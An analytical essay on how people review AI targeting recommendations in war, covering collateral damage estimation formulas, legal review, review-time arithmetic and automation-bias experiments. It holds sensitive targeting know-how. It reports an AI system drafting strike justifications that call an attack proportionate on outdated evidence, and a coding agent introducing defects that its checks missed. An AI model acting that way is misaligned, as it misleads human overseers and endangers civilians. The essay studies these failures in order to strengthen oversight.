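The regional commander or a delegate must normally approve taking a site off the no-strike list. Staff may skip that procedure when troops are taking fire from the site, or when intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent. If a protected site has become a military target and shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, commands should have its no-strike entry removed from the database. Analysts should keep the site under review, but if nobody has photographed it for 14 months, they could miss its return to civilian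 use and the entry could be removed wrongly.

The drone footage arrives and shows soldiers unloading long crates at the north end of the warehouse on both nights. By day, clinic workers collect boxes from the south end. The system and the innocent explanation were both partly right. The building is what the Joint Chiefs call dual-use, a valid military target that also serves civilians.

Civilian-harm staff can add facts that a red team could not work out by reasoning. They might know that the clinic vaccinates children on Thursdays, that it is the only one in the district, and that its refrigerators are powered by a cable from the warehouse. They can also ask aid organisations which buildings are in use and correct the no-strike list. A 2022 Pentagon action plan on civilian harm called for both these specialists and red teams, though the Pentagon has since cut most of the specialist posts.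 Zhou and Greipl suggest using AI for some of this work, such as gathering public information on where civilians are and mapping how pieces of infrastructure depend on each other.

### How collateral damage estimation works

The American method starts with five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there protected people or objects within the weapon's range of effects? Would another weapon or method harm them less and still achieve the objective? How many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Is the harm excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

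Positive identification means establishing from observation and analysis that the object is the intended target. Staff do this when they develop the target and again before they attack. The estimation analyst must confirm that someone else has made the identification, and the process stops if no one has. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so a careful estimate can't replace this step.

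The analyst then works through up to five levels, and at levels 1 to 4 draws a hazard area around the target. Its radius depends on the weapon's effects and on errors in aiming and in locating the target. For example, suppose 90 percent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aim point, and 90 percent of targets lie within 8 metres of their recorded position. The combined error is the square root of 6² + 8², or 10 metres. If the hazard area contains nothing protected, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to a more detailed level, which usually has a smaller hazard area and tighter restrictions on the attack.

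| Level | What the analyst considers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon; also dual use and chemical or environmental hazards | Less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open |
| 2 | Guided weapons as a class | Same |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | Same |
| 4 | Usually a warhead that explodes inside the target or underground; the construction of nearby buildings | Less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings from blast |
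| 5 | The expected number of civilian casualties | A casualty limit in the rules of engagement |

Staff can reduce the harm by burying the warhead before it explodes, moving the aim point, or changing the direction of attack, since most fragments fly forward. Each restriction also makes the attack more likely to fail or endanger the crew.

Dual-use targets always go to level 5, where the formula for each building is:

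casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose 1,500 square feet of the clinic lie inside the hazard area, with 8 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 2 at night. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, and here it is 0.25 because only the outer half of the hazard radius reaches the clinic. The estimate is therefore 3 casualties by day and 0.75 at night.

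All 6,000 square feet of the warehouse are affected. Occupancy is 1 person per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.25 at night. In a dual-use building the factor is 1.0, and everyone inside counts as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. The warehouse therefore adds 6 casualties by day and 1.5 at night. The totals are 9 by day and, after rounding up, 3 at night.

If staff had accepted the system's label, they would have treated the warehouse as purely military and left the people inside it out of the calculation. The estimates would then have been 3 by day and 1 at night. An identification error can therefore make a strike look safer when it actually puts more people at risk.

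Under the 2015 instruction, staff compared these totals with a casualty cut-off in the rules of engagement. If the cut-off were 5, they could mark the strike "night attack only" and call the estimate low. If both totals exceeded it, the decision would go to the Secretary of Defense or the president, unless they had delegated it. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that commanders have to discuss what harm is acceptable when there is such a number. She has a point, but a cut-off can also look like an allowance. Even under a cut-off of 5, three casualties could be excessive if the warehouse held only a few crates.

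The estimate assumes that the weapon works, and it does not count passing cars or pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict. It excludes secondary explosions, which may be the greatest danger here because a bomb that sets off the munitions could destroy the clinic. It also leaves out patients who later die because the only clinic in the district has closed. The instruction prohibits staff from presenting the result as a precise casualty count.

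It is hard to tell from public sources how accurate the estimates are on average. Defense Daily quotes a proposal to check whether they are systematically too high or too low and to recalibrate them. Analysts qualify in a five-day course, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus. When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew can make a quicker field estimate, usually by voice and without level 4. The instruction calls this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk.

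A high estimate also does not prevent an attack by itself. The 2015 instruction says that the method should not be the sole justification for delaying fire on a legal military target. A high estimate therefore sends the decision to a higher authority or leads to a change of weapon.

### Legal advice and the drafted justification

The military lawyer has to advise on whether the warehouse is a military objective now, whether the expected harm is excessive and whether any feasible precautions remain. The confidence score helps answer only part of the first question. Even if it is perfectly calibrated, 0.87 is the probability that the building was a munitions store when the satellite passed over it. If there were an 80 percent chance that such a store was still in use 14 months later, the probability that the warehouse is one now would be about 70 percent. Neither probability measures the military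 advantage of destroying the warehouse or how many deaths that advantage would justify.

The lawfulness of an attack also depends on more than whether the target was correctly identified. A reasonable mistake about a building does not necessarily make the attack unlawful, and an attack on a real munitions store can still be unlawful because of the expected civilian harm. So no formula turns 0.87 into the probability that an attack is lawful.

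The task becomes harder if the system also drafts the legal justification. There are now more reports that American software does something like this, but they are not much firmer than the earlier ones. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Brennan Center also says this is "reportedly" happening, but the two accounts may share a source.

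The draft might state that the warehouse is a munitions store, that its loss would weaken the enemy's supply, that a daytime attack would cause an estimated three civilian casualties, and that the attack is therefore proportionate. The claim that the building is a munitions store relies on the old image, and the casualty estimate is too low because it assumes that claim is true. Nobody has weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, so the draft has no basis for calling the attack proportionate.

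A protocol can deal with this by changing the order of work. The lawyer should see the evidence and write down a provisional view before opening the draft. Someone should then trace every factual sentence in the draft to its source, and the red team should write the case against the strike. Without such changes, the legal review may stop being a separate check. The ICRC warns that when one system merges steps that people used to do separately, the user may be left to decide only whether to trust the system.

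The wording of a request to a language model could also affect its answer. Kwik gives an invented example in which hurried officers phrase their questions urgently and the model then favours speed over accuracy. The officers don't notice, and they approve civilian targets for a month. No such failure is on record, but it is plausible enough that the file should include the exact request as well as the answer.

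### The decision and the final check

Some targets need approval from a higher authority even when the casualty estimate is low. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class a target as sensitive if the likely civilian harm, political consequences or other adverse effects exceed thresholds usually given in the rules of engagement. A target is sensitive if weapon effects would cross a border, and may be sensitive if a strike could release toxic chemicals.

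The operator should report the facts that could provoke a reaction from foreign governments, but he isn't expected to predict that reaction. In this case, the facts are that a foreign organisation runs the clinic, its staff include foreign nationals and no other clinic serves the district. The commander's staff can then judge whether the strike has to go to the Secretary of Defense.

The operator recommends deferring the strike. The north end of the warehouse seems to hold munitions, and the night estimate is fairly low, but nobody has assessed what would happen to the clinic if the munitions exploded. The footage also shows the army lorries using an empty road outside the town. Attacking them there might bring much of the same advantage with far less danger to civilians. Anyone who defers a strike should record what information is missing, who will get it and when the commander will look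 again. Otherwise the target may return to the list a week later with the same evidence, and the reviewer may be less patient.

The record should contain the system's original output, the age of each input, the new footage, the casualty calculation with its assumptions, any dissent and the reasons for the decision. Kwik recommends that systems log all their inputs and outputs, and that units report errors to each other as well as to their superiors. A unit that finds a medical store inside a supposed munitions depot may dismiss it as an oddity, but if four units report the same thing, the model probably misidentifies warehouses near clinics.

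Suppose the commander later approves a night strike. Staff must then identify the target again and check it against the latest no-strike list. Albergotti reports that people recheck the targets of planned American strikes in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A reviewer with an outdated file may see nothing odd, so the check works better if the comparison is compulsory.

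Even a check the day before cannot show who will be there at the time of the strike. Someone has to watch the warehouse until the crew releases the bomb, with a working line to the crew and authority to call off the strike. If an ambulance stops between the two buildings, or the clinic opens for an emergency at two in the morning, the estimate of three casualties no longer applies.

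## How much checking a given tempo allows

The operator in the warehouse case had two days. An operations centre that receives 1,000 recommendations a day cannot spend two days on each. The number of wrong targets it approves depends on the number of recommendations (N), the share of them that are wrong (e) and the chance that an operator catches a wrong one (d):

wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − d)

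Suppose, for illustration, that 20 operators each work a 12-hour shift and together handle 1,000 recommendations a day. They have 14.4 minutes for each one, if they lose no time to breaks, calls to lawyers or waiting for files to load. If 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong and the operators catch 60 percent of those, they miss 20 of the 50 wrong targets each day, or 600 in a 30-day month.

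During busy hours, operators also have less than the average time per recommendation. If ten operators are on duty and 500 recommendations arrive in four hours, each recommendation can get 4.8 minutes of one operator's time.

No armed force appears to have published e or d for a targeting system in combat, so the formula cannot predict how many wrong targets a real unit approves. It is more useful for comparing ways to organise the review.

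### What a second check adds

Suppose a second operator checks every target the first one approved, and also misses 40 percent of errors. If the two operators' misses are independent, the number of wrong targets that pass drops from 20 to 8. But if the errors come from an outdated database that both operators read, the second operator misses the same errors and all 20 still pass. Most real pairs probably fall between these two cases. Beyer's second-source bill would not rule out both operators relying on the same outdated database.

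A second check also takes time. If the same 20 operators check everything twice, each check gets 7.2 minutes. If the shorter time lowers each operator's catch rate to 40 percent, 18 wrong targets pass even when the checks are fully independent, which is hardly better than one slower check. The result is considerably worse than one slower check if both operators rely on the same database, because 30 wrong targets then pass.

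Checking also removes valid targets. An operator who wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 950 correct recommendations loses about 48 of them a day, while correctly rejecting 30 wrong ones. A commander who looked into the rejections would find that most were mistaken, and might well press the operators to approve more. If a second, independent operator can also reject targets, the daily loss rises to about 93. The second check stops 12 more wrong targets and 45 more valid ones. That may be acceptable for warehouses, which can go back on the list the next day, but less so for launchers, which may fire before then.

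With more than two reviewers, it matters how the unit combines their opinions. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51 percent of them. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The students also shared a bias, since they all knew that cancerous cells were rare.

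If three operators each catch 40 percent of errors independently, a majority vote would catch only 35 percent. If any one of them could block a target, they would catch 78 percent, but they would also block many more valid targets. A protocol with several reviewers should therefore let a single objection block a target until someone has answered it.

### Why operators miss rare errors

The value of d changes with the work, although it has been fixed so far. An operator in the example sees 50 recommendations per shift, two or three of them wrong. At an error rate of 1 percent, the operator would see one wrong recommendation every two shifts.

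People miss rare things more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target item fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When the item was rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting it, but their ability to tell it from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. If this carries over to targeting, operators would be less ready to call a recommendation wrong when wrong ones are rare, and teaching them to recognise munitions stores better would do little to reduce the errors they miss.

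The effect is probably smaller in an operations centre than in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and targeting staff rarely get such feedback. Small studies also reported bigger effects than large ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The participants were searching pictures for tumours, weapons or letters, which is a different task from spotting an outdated entry in a target folder.

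Long shifts may also make checking less reliable. Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare items to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

One partial remedy is to plant test cases among the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. The students found more of the real Ts when the experimenters mixed in 50 extra trials, all or half of which contained a T, and gave feedback on those trials. False alarms stayed rare, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which reports an earlier experiment with a similar method, found an increase. The benefit depended on how closely the planted items resembled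 the real ones. Planting outdated images among target recommendations might therefore help operators notice other outdated images, but not a phone that its owner has lent to his brother. Operators would also need a very reliable way to keep the planted cases from ever reaching a weapon.

### Why a more accurate system can make people careless

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed research on automation bias in health care and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes the review's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied between high and low, and concludes that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That goes slightly further than the finding,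 since the two kinds of automation also differed in how consistent their accuracy was. Lyell and Coiera warn that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

A recent experiment with programmers fits the pattern, though its numbers are small. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes 36 people doing coding tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after the agent had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 after it had done one task correctly. Many felt confident while missing the defects, so asking operators whether they are paying attention would be a poor test.

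Part of the reason is that people check less. In Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi's experiment on prescribing, participants checked prescriptions less when they had decision support, and those who checked less made more errors when the software was wrong.

A more accurate model can be worth adopting even if it makes operators less careful. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate in the example from 5 percent to 2 percent, and the operators relax and catch only 40 percent of errors. Then 12 wrong targets pass each day instead of 20. If the operators stopped checking altogether, 20 would pass, the same as before the upgrade. But the gain is lost if the army also speeds up. If it goes from 1,000 to 5,000 recommendations a day with the same relaxed operators, 60 wrong targets pass each day.

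### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some times and error rates from three experiments it ran in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In them, software teams built AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

| Experiment | Task | People without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
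| DASH 1 | Decide which actions are possible against an object | Seven times slower than with the tools | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH 3 | Build complete plans of action | About 19 minutes; 48 percent valid | Under a minute; 97 percent valid for the best tool |

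The DASH 1 figures come from *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an account by the Air Force's public affairs staff. The battle managers worked on similar scenarios first without the tools and then with them, so some of the gain may come from practice.

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour for roughly 20 problems. A person reading all of one tool's output in that hour would have less than 0.6 seconds per solution. Nobody would read 300 answers to one problem, so software would have to choose the few that a person sees, and that choice would need checking too. Henley also mentions a case in which one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations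 from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. If 30 percent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, a tool would produce 1,800 invalid solutions an hour.

The errors were not easy to spot either. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude described subtle mistakes, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather, and said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The developers had only two weeks to write the software.

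Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, 97 percent of the AI plans were valid, against 48 percent of the human ones. But these figures compare the best tool with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. He also said that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the briefing data for it beforehand, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

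The speed advantage is too large for these caveats to explain, and the best tool's plans were probably better than those the stressed staff wrote. But the results are of limited use for the review formula. A plan counted as "valid" if it made tactical sense, which doesn't show whether the object at the aim point is a munitions store or a clinic. The published results also omit how many of the faulty plans the operators caught, so they provide a rough estimate of e for planning but no estimate of d.

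Later experiments have not filled the gap. In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain as saying that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one, but analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further DASH experiment but gives no times or error rates.

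### Triage and more staff

An army that wants to keep its tempo can give risky recommendations more review time and routine ones less. Suppose that in the original example someone sorts the 1,000 recommendations into 200 risky ones, which contain 30 of the 50 errors, and 800 routine ones. The risky ones get 40 minutes each, which leaves 8 minutes for each of the others. If operators catch 80 percent of errors in 40 minutes and 50 percent in 8, then 16 wrong targets pass instead of 20, a modest gain that requires no extra staff.

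Whether triage helps depends on how well the cases are sorted. If the risky pile contains only 10 of the 50 errors, no better than picking at random, 22 wrong targets pass and triage has made things worse. Sorting by the model's own confidence score makes this more likely, because the score can be high for errors the model cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the American food-aid programme, illustrates that even an AI that catches every error of the kinds it can detect will miss the other kinds, so reviewers also need to examine some cases the AI has not flagged.

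It would be safer to sort targets by facts that do not depend on the model, such as the age of the newest image, the distance to a clinic or school, and whether civilians also use the building. These facts also indicate how bad a mistake would be, as well as how likely. Operators should also fully review a random sample of the targets sorted as routine, because otherwise nobody would find out if the sorting had failed, and because the label "routine" might itself make people less careful.

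Extra staff would allow more time for each check. Giving every recommendation a full hour would take 84 operators instead of 20, or 417 at 5,000 recommendations a day. These numbers are plausible for a large military, given that the 2003 targeting cell had more than 2,000 people. But armies buy the software partly to save staff, and extra operators, like a red team, cannot supply missing evidence.

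For deliberate targets, the work can start long before the war. If the 20 operators spent a year on 1,000 folders, each folder would get almost 88 hours. The folders would still need a fresh check shortly before the strike, and that check would have to fit the tempo of the campaign.

### A legal minimum time

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule would exclude defensive systems that must act without any delay.

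ARI argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they gain little from more time after about 7. Its sources are a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on telling friend from foe in combat. Glancing at a road is much simpler than checking a target. ARI also says that with 10 seconds or less, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it. By that reasoning, five seconds is also too short. ARI concedes that its minimum is not optimal and cannot guarantee meaningful oversight, and that operators also need training and well-designed screens.

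Very little of the warehouse review fits into five seconds. An operator could read the label, glance at live video for an ambulance or a crowd, and press a stop button. The operator might also notice a warning about an old image or a nearby clinic, if software had already run those checks and displayed the result. The operator would not have time to seek an independent source, think of an innocent explanation, estimate collateral damage, ask a lawyer or write down reasons. A five-second check can therefore serve as a last chance to stop an attack that others have already reviewed, but it cannot replace their review.

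The proposal covers autonomous engagements, so it would change little for a system like Maven, which already requires human approval. Extending it to AI recommendations would hardly slow operators down. At the proposed minimum of five seconds per target, one operator could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The 20 seconds per name reported from Gaza is four times that minimum.

A minimum review time long enough to matter would work mainly by limiting the number of strikes. If the law required 30 minutes per target, the 20 operators could review 480 targets a day. About 10 wrong targets would pass instead of 20, even if the operators became no better at catching errors, but the army would also approve only about half as many valid targets. Extra time might not improve the catch rate much on its own. Becker and colleagues note that people still tended to miss rare items when forced to wait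 before answering. A rule that set a longer minimum for buildings than for launchers, and specified what the operator had to check in that time, would be more likely to improve the catch rate.

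## Experiments on whether people follow wrong targeting advice

There are no published figures on how often operators catch wrong recommendations in real operations. The closest substitute is a handful of experiments in which people tell friend from enemy, or decide whether to approve imaginary strikes, with advice that the researchers control. Military cadets followed wrong advice in about 4 percent of rounds, while people in a simulated drone campaign changed their minds about two times in three when a robot disagreed with them. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the researchers counted and how much evidence people had to check the advice against.

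### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had taken part in an earlier survey in nine countries.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then played ten real rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. The last five rounds were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

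After each answer, participants usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the conditions or as still in testing and training, and chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

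The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could see from the picture when the advice was wrong. Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) for civilians. A gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment may not have measured anything special about machines, since cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. They switched nearly twice as often, though, when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, which is fair, since cadets had nothing else to judge the adviser by. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one. A reassuring label on a real system could also lead operators to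 follow wrong advice if its test results no longer apply.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because Kahn and colleagues divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

They also ran a regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, and found rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These rates are higher almost entirely because they exclude the rounds with correct advice. If half of the advice was wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 rounds and civilians in 143 of 796, or 7.8 and 18.0 percent without adjustment.

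Even in some of these rounds, the participant had already made the wrong choice, such as mistaking an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, and the wrong advice matched it. Practice scores of 77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for civilians give a rough idea of how common this was.

| Wrong advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
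| Rounds with wrong advice, if half of the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer, if first answers were as accurate as in practice | about 10% | about 35% |

The last row is the most relevant to automation bias but the least certain. First answers may well have been worse in the real rounds than in the practice rounds, because participants had less time and saw less of the aircraft.

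A more serious problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion seem too high. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. For cadets, 44.4 percent is 229 rounds. If about 258 rounds had correct advice, cadets rejected it almost nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe, because they identified three-quarters of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice would usually have matched the answer they had already given.

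This is probably because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly said "enemy", saw the algorithm agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Judging by the practice scores, cadets had a wrong answer to correct in only about 59 of the 258 rounds. So the 45 percent is not a usable rate of algorithm aversion, and we can't learn much from the finding that cadets were as averse as civilians.

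The important number for a review protocol is how many errors get through, including those where no one switched answers. On the same rough assumptions, cadets would have ended up with the wrong answer in about 31 percent of the rounds with wrong advice. In 23 percent they had made the same mistake as the algorithm before seeing its advice, and in about 8 percent they gave up a right answer. Civilians would have ended up wrong in about 66 percent of these rounds, and in 48 percent they had already made the mistake before seeing the advice. If these estimates are roughly right, a protocol that stopped cadets from ever deferring to the algorithm would still have let through most of their errors.

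### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two groups differed in several other ways.

Skill is the most obvious difference. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers, even though they could see the whole aircraft and had no time limit. Some probably hadn't understood the task or weren't trying hard. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer and some reason to listen to an adviser.

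The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, which suggests that skill does not explain all of it. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. A participant who knew the aircraft well and one who guessed luckily could both get four right, so the adjustment probably accounted for only part of the difference in skill.

Another problem is that the civilians were surveyed in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still know little about AI. But three years of chatbots making things up could easily have changed how people treat advice from an algorithm. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while civilians leaned clearly towards agreeing. The cadets might have learned this scepticism at West Point, or they might have picked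 it up from chatbots, as the general public could have by 2025.

The regression gives slight evidence that AI education was not what protected the cadets. After controlling for group, it found that participants' knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. If AI lessons had protected the cadets, one would expect better-informed participants to have done better. General military training, the selection of cadets or their effort could still help explain the result. Only 236 of the 529 cadets whom the course director emailed completed the survey, and they may have been the keener ones.

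The cadets were probably less easily misled than the civilians, but training is only one of several possible explanations. Comparing the cadets with American students tested in the same month would help show whether training made the difference, and testing cadets before and after a course would be better still.

### Drone strikes with a robot partner

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a much bleaker result, one with 135 university students in a laboratory and one with 423 American adults online. Before the task, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers told them that sparing enemies would also lead to innocent deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

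In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible. In fact it did not analyse the images, and it disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, regardless of the correct answer.

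| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Made a firing decision that went against their first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In its press release *Study* (2024), the researchers' university, UC Merced, rounded these results to "about two-thirds" of people changing their minds and accuracy falling from about 70 to about 50 percent. The release left out that the accuracy figures after advice apply only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy barely changed. Averaged over all rounds, final accuracy was probably about 63 percent for the students and 53 percent for the online participants. Random advice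 still reduced accuracy substantially, but by about half as much as the press release implies.

The results differ from those of the aircraft experiment partly because the denominators differ. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only in rounds where the robot disagreed with the participant. The closest comparable figure for the civilians who identified aircraft is the estimate of about 35 percent, rather than 9 percent.

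The rest probably has to do with what people could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could tell the answer from the shape of the wings and tail. In the drone task, they had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100 on average, and those who changed their answers to match the robot's had been less confident than those who didn't. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

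Nobody told the students whether their answers were right, so they had almost no way to discover that the robot was useless. Their only clue was how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was always right would have contradicted a typical student in three or four of the 12 rounds, and this one did so in six. That difference would be hard to notice during the task. If automation bias means following a machine against the available evidence, much of this behaviour doesn't qualify, because the students had hardly any evidence. Their position seems closer to that of an operator who has one old image, no second source and a system that presents its recommendations with confidence.

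The robot's manner seems to have mattered little. Some online participants got verdicts from a box-shaped machine that only displayed text, and they reversed their decisions 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent with a talking humanoid. The results may therefore apply to a plain screen better than the use of robots suggests.

When the robot happened to agree with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement carried no information. An operator who runs a second model on the same old image could similarly become more confident. More encouragingly, participants in both experiments were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. People may therefore resist bad advice to fire more than bad advice to hold back, at least in a simulation that begins with pictures of children.

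### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians in the aircraft comparison came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults did the same task, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The researchers scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

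People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn connect this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their grasp of it. In their explanation, people with no background distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and people with a lot know when to question it.

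If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make operators more inclined to follow the system than no introduction. The experiment doesn't establish that, because participants weren't taught about AI. It compared people who already differed in background and probably in other ways that the researchers could only partly adjust for.

The curve also counts switches to correct advice, so it doesn't show how often people were wrong to switch. In the appendix, among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's corrections rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. That suggests better judgement about when to follow the advice. Results at the top of the scale need some caution, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions fully right.

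Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right switched over 25 percent of the time. Participants overall also switched more often in the harder rounds.

Describing the algorithm as extensively tested made people more likely to follow it, but mainly if they already trusted AI more than average. People who distrusted AI gave more weight to their general opinion of it than to what the researchers told them about this particular algorithm. An army that publishes good test results may therefore reassure mainly the operators who were already comfortable with AI.

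### Officers and military personnel

Most participants in the studies above were cadets or civilians. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, instead surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated a series of hypothetical AI technologies for use in a large war. The technologies varied in nine ways, including precision, autonomy, expected casualties and legal oversight.

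On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and average trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest. These preferences are sensible, and they are evidence against the idea that officers trust any technology that uses AI.

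But the officers only read descriptions of these properties, and none of them had to notice that a particular recommendation was wrong. An officer who wants 95 percent precision when reading a description might still accept a recommendation that mislabels a warehouse. Lushenko also warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers may approve technologies they do not trust.

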